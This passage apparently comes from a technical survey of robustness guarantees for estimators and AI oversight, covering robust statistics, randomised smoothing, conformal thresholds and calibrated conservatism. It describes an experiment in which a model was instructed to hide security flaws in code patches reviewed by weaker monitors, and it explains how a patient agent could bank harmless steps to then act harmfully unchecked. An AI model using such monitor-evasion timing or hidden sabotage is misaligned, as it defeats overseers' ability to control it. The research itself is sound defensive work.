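where s₁₂ is the covariance of the first two variables, and so on. In their distribution of problems, the covariances are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so the three terms are uncorrelated.

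Suppose one argument supplies the sum of the first two terms and another the sum of the last two. The accurate linear combination gives each sum a weight of 2/3. It counts the middle term 4/3 times and the others 2/3 times, so its errors are uncorrelated with both sums. If the sums had no term in common, the right weight for each would be 1, and if they were identical it could be 1/2. The weights therefore depend on how many terms the sums share.

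Twenty variables give about 650 million terms, and a short formula can stand for a huge number of them. Christiano and colleagues proved that counting the shared terms is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any logic puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof constructs two sums whose shared terms correspond to the solutions of such a puzzle. Random sampling can approximate the count, but their method can take exponentially long when the sums are nearly identical. They conjecture that no efficient method, linear or not, is accurate for every pair of sums.

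#### Why the researchers rejected it

Requiring an estimator to be accurate can also force it to give impossible answers. The permanent of a square matrix is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. It is very hard to compute, but simple estimates can be made from the row sums, the column sums or the total of all entries. Regression can combine these three estimates accurately. But for a 3-by-3 matrix with a 10 in one corner and zeros elsewhere, the combined estimate is about −2.5. The true permanent is 0, and a matrix with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent.

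A more natural merge multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the estimate based on the total. It gives 0 here and is never negative for such matrices, but it isn't accurate over any natural distribution.

The researchers' biggest objection was that the choice of D seemed arbitrary, since they wanted estimates that made sense without D. This objection matters more under selection, because whoever chooses the problems can depart from D. The researchers concluded that accuracy was inadequate, but they had no satisfactory replacement. Alignment Research Center's *Research update* says that linearity and respect for proofs have "stood the test of time" but still allow unreasonable estimators. The paper lists cherry-picked arguments as a separate open problem.

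### Adversaries who control part of the data

Robust statistics covers an adversary who supplies a limited share of the data. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) starts with the simplest case, estimating the centre of a normal distribution. An adversary who controls a single data point can move the mean as far as they like by making that point large enough, but they can barely move the median.

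Suppose an adversary adds points until they make up 10% of the data. If all of them are far to the right, the median moves up to the honest data's 55.6th percentile (0.5/0.9). In a normal distribution this is 0.14 standard deviations above the centre, however extreme the added points are. An adversary who can instead replace 10% of the points will also remove honest ones from the left, which moves the median to the honest data's 60th percentile, a shift of 0.25 standard deviations. More data reduces sampling error but not these shifts.

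Taking the median of each coordinate separately works badly in many dimensions. An adversary who adds 10% of the data can shift every coordinate by 0.14, which moves the estimate a total distance of 0.14√d in d dimensions, or 14 in 10,000 dimensions. Tukey's median avoids this by finding a point that is central in every direction. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) quotes a formula that limits its shift to 0.28 under 10% contamination, in any number of dimensions above one. This limit becomes infinite when the contamination reaches a third. But computing Tukey's median is NP-hard, so it is impractical with more than a few dimensions.

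In 2016 Kamath and others found an efficient alternative whose error does not grow with the dimension. It works because outliers that move the mean far also raise the variance in that direction. If an adversary puts 10% of the data at a point 10 standard deviations from the mean, the mean moves by about 1 standard deviation, but the variance in that direction rises from 1 to about 10. An algorithm can look for directions with too much variance, remove the points that cause it and repeat.

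A developer who collects ratings from many people could use these methods to limit the influence of a few dishonest raters. The methods give no protection if someone finds a response that the honest raters misjudge, because the median rating will then be wrong. The exact limits also hold only if the honest data follow a known kind of distribution.

### Small changes to an input

Randomised smoothing gives a worst-case guarantee for a classifier, so it is one of the few methods here that protect each input. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed the standard version for images in 2019. The method adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label.

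Suppose there are two possible verdicts, the noise in each coordinate is normal with standard deviation σ, and the winning verdict has probability p. No change to the input smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here R is an ordinary straight-line distance, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. Among classifiers with the same p, the easiest to overturn has a flat boundary between the verdicts. Such a boundary lies exactly σΦ⁻¹(p) from the input, and the smoothed verdict changes only when the input crosses it.

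With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. If an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, an attacker could change every pixel by 0.011 without altering the verdict, however the attacker chose the changes.

The number of noisy copies needed grows quickly with the guaranteed radius. If 4,000 copies all get the same verdict, we can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.99925, which gives a radius of 1.59. Doubling that radius with the same noise would take about 28 billion copies without one disagreement. More noise also increases the radius, but it hides details that the classifier needs.

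#### Why this does not cover free choice of text

Words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so methods for text use other kinds of noise. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes words at random and certifies that no attacker can change the verdict with fewer than a certain number of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

As a simplified example, suppose the classifier deletes each word with probability 0.9 and calls 99% of the shortened copies safe. If an attacker replaces r words, a copy loses all r new words with probability 0.9ʳ, and such a copy could equally have come from the original text. The classifier therefore still calls at least a fraction 0.9ʳ − 0.01 of copies safe. This is 52% for six words and 47% for seven, so the certificate covers up to six replacements.

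With a 50,000-word vocabulary, replacing six words in a 200-word text can produce about 10³⁹ variations. But there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible texts of that length, and an attacker who writes a request from scratch can use any of them. Huang and colleagues made the deletion rate depend on the length of the text, which increased the average certified number of edits by more than half. A complete paraphrase may change every word, though, and they acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that keep a text's meaning.

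The certificate also guarantees only that the verdict won't change. If the original verdict was wrong, every certified variation gets the same wrong verdict. A certified variation can reverse a sentence's meaning by inserting one "not", and the classifier will still return the original verdict.

*CluCERT* (2025) notes that smoothing has had limited use in text and that running a large language model many times for each certificate takes a lot of compute. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to models that accept both images and text, but certifies only the image.

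### Thresholds that adjust to mistakes

Conformal methods use past cases to set a margin of error, without assuming that the estimator is accurate. Suppose a developer knows the grader's error on 999 answers and takes the 950th smallest error as the margin. If the next answer is exchangeable with those 999, meaning that every order of the 1,000 answers was equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The error therefore exceeds the margin with probability at most 5%.

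A student who searches for an overrated answer breaks the assumption that cases are exchangeable, because that answer is much more likely than the others to have the largest error. Online versions of the method don't need this assumption and instead adjust the threshold after each mistake.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply this idea to AI agents. At each step an agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score U. One of the options is a safe baseline, such as doing nothing. Several overseers, which may be weaker models, also score each action, and Δ is the total difference between their scores for the action and for the baseline. The system picks the action with the highest

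U − λΔ,

so a higher λ makes it more cautious. Each action then incurs a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the system updates λ by adding η(ℓ − α), where α is the target rate of harm and η sets the size of the adjustment.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps, λ has changed by η times the total loss minus η times αT, so

average loss = α + (final λ − starting λ)/(ηT).

Once λ passes some level λ*, the system always picks the baseline, the loss is zero and λ falls again. It can therefore never exceed λ* by more than η, and the average loss is at most

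α + ((λ* − starting λ)/η + 1)/T.

This argument doesn't depend on how the situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary chooses each one after seeing everything that has happened so far.

#### A test with sabotaged code

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, at different levels of effort. Half the time, it had instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch alongside a few random files from the project. The low-effort patch served as the baseline.

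| Policy | Sabotaged patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the low-effort patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but with a target of 5% it lost most of the benefit of the stronger patches. The loss was smaller in a text game that offered unethical choices. With a target of 15%, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% of steps without reducing the agent's reward.

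#### What the controller has to see

The guarantee assumes that the system learns the true loss after each step. The researchers knew which patches they had sabotaged, but a real developer might not find out. If people notice only one harmful action in ten, holding the observed rate at 5% allows a true rate of 50%. Random errors in the observed losses and limited delays in observing them weaken the guarantee much less.

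The overseers also have to see some difference between a harmful action and the baseline. If every overseer scores the two identically, Δ is zero and no value of λ will stop the action. If the difference is 0.01 and the harmful action is more useful by 1, λ has to reach 100. With η = 0.3 and a starting λ of 0, the second term of the bound would take about 33,000 steps to fall to 1 percentage point.

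The guarantee covers only an average, so a patient adversary could exploit it. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a thousand harmless steps lower λ by 5, and the agent could then do harm about 50 times in a row before λ recovered. In the software test, Overman and Bayati prevented this by never letting λ fall below zero. But a single catastrophe in a million steps would still meet a 5% target, and they say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

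### Limits on the adversary's computing power

Cryptographers usually show that breaking a code would take more computing power than anyone has, though an adversary with unlimited time might still break it. An estimator could have a similar guarantee against selection. The closest existing example is multiaccuracy over a class that contains every selection rule a program of a certain size can compute.

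The main obstacle to testing an estimator against every program of 10,000 bits is computation. By the same uniform bound as before, testing to within 0.001 would take about 14 billion labelled cases, but nobody could run all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs. A rule that selects inputs with a secret 256-bit key would fit easily within 10,000 bits, and we would not expect any efficient search to find it. Casacuberta and colleagues construct their uninformative estimators using functions of this kind, which look random to every rule in the class.

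In practice, developers can correct only the errors that their own search finds. Correcting those errors may be enough against users with far less computing power than the developer. It is less likely to be enough when the adversary is a training run that uses most of the developer's computing power, or the model it produces.

Similar guarantees for arguments are less developed. Christiano and colleagues suggest considering cherry-picked arguments from an adversary with limited computing power, but they don't propose an estimator that resists such an adversary. Prover-estimator debate offers a partial guarantee, because its bound on a dishonest prover includes an error that the estimator can reduce by computing more. ARC's newer estimators have an explicit computing budget, but there is no proof that they resist an adversary with a smaller budget.

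### Ruling out only false reassurance

For many safety decisions, underestimating a risk is much worse than overestimating it. A one-sided guarantee rules out only underestimates, so it still allows false alarms.

If the sum of the twenty digits measured a risk, a reviewer could count every hidden digit as 9. An advocate who wants a low figure could never get it below the real sum of 78, and would reach 78 by revealing every digit. Someone who wants a high figure could keep it at 180 by revealing nothing. The rule therefore works best when the party that wants approval also holds the evidence.

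Respect for proofs similarly protects heuristic estimators, since no further argument can push an estimate below a proven minimum. This helps only if someone has supplied the proof, and an adversary may still be able to move the estimate within the proven limits. Christiano and colleagues describe an existing algorithm for logic circuits that satisfies both respect for proofs and linearity, but even uninformative arguments change its estimates.

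Proven bounds are often too loose to use. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center believed that proving tight bounds on interesting behaviour in large networks was out of reach. A short proof might not exist, or might be too hard to find. AI systems have since become much better at finding proofs, but that does not help when no short proof exists. A reviewer who assumed the worst about everything unproved would probably reject every large model.

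False alarms also add up in everyday use. Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful, and a filter certifies 80% of the harmless requests and blocks everything else. It will block about 20 harmless requests for every harmful one. Prover-estimator debate has a milder version of this tradeoff, since it rejects some true claims whose arguments are unstable.

### Comparing the guarantees

Differential privacy, the defence for tests that people reuse, is included here for comparison.

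| Guarantee | Selector covered | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform bound | Anyone who picks from a list of candidates after seeing the test data | List fixed in advance; test cases drawn from the right distribution | Data grows with the logarithm of the list's length |
| Multiaccuracy | Anyone who picks inputs by a rule in a chosen class | The rule selects a fairly large share of inputs | A search for rules that correlate with the errors, and much labelled data |
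| Calibration | Anyone who picks the highest of n scores | Calibration error well below 1/n | Labelled data across the range of scores |
| Accuracy of a heuristic estimator | Nobody who picks problems or arguments freely | A fixed distribution of problems | Exact linear merging is #P-hard |
| Differential privacy | Anyone who bases new questions on earlier answers | Independent, secret data | Noisy answers, and a limit of about n² questions |
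| Robust statistics | Anyone who controls a limited share of the data | Honest data of a known kind | A lasting error, and harder computation in many dimensions |
| Randomised smoothing | Anyone who makes a small change to an input | The original verdict is right | Thousands of model runs per input, and lost detail |
| Conformal margin | None, since the next case must be unselected | Exchangeable cases | Labelled past cases |
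| Calibrated conservatism | Anyone who picks the sequence of situations | Observed losses, a safe baseline and overseers who notice a difference | Less useful actions, and no protection against rare catastrophes |
| Limit on computing power | Anyone with less computing power than a set budget | Some errors are too hard for that adversary to find | Developers must search at least as hard as the adversary |
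| One-sided bound | Anyone who wants a risk to look smaller | Valid proofs, or worst-case values for whatever is missing | False alarms, and often bounds too loose to use |
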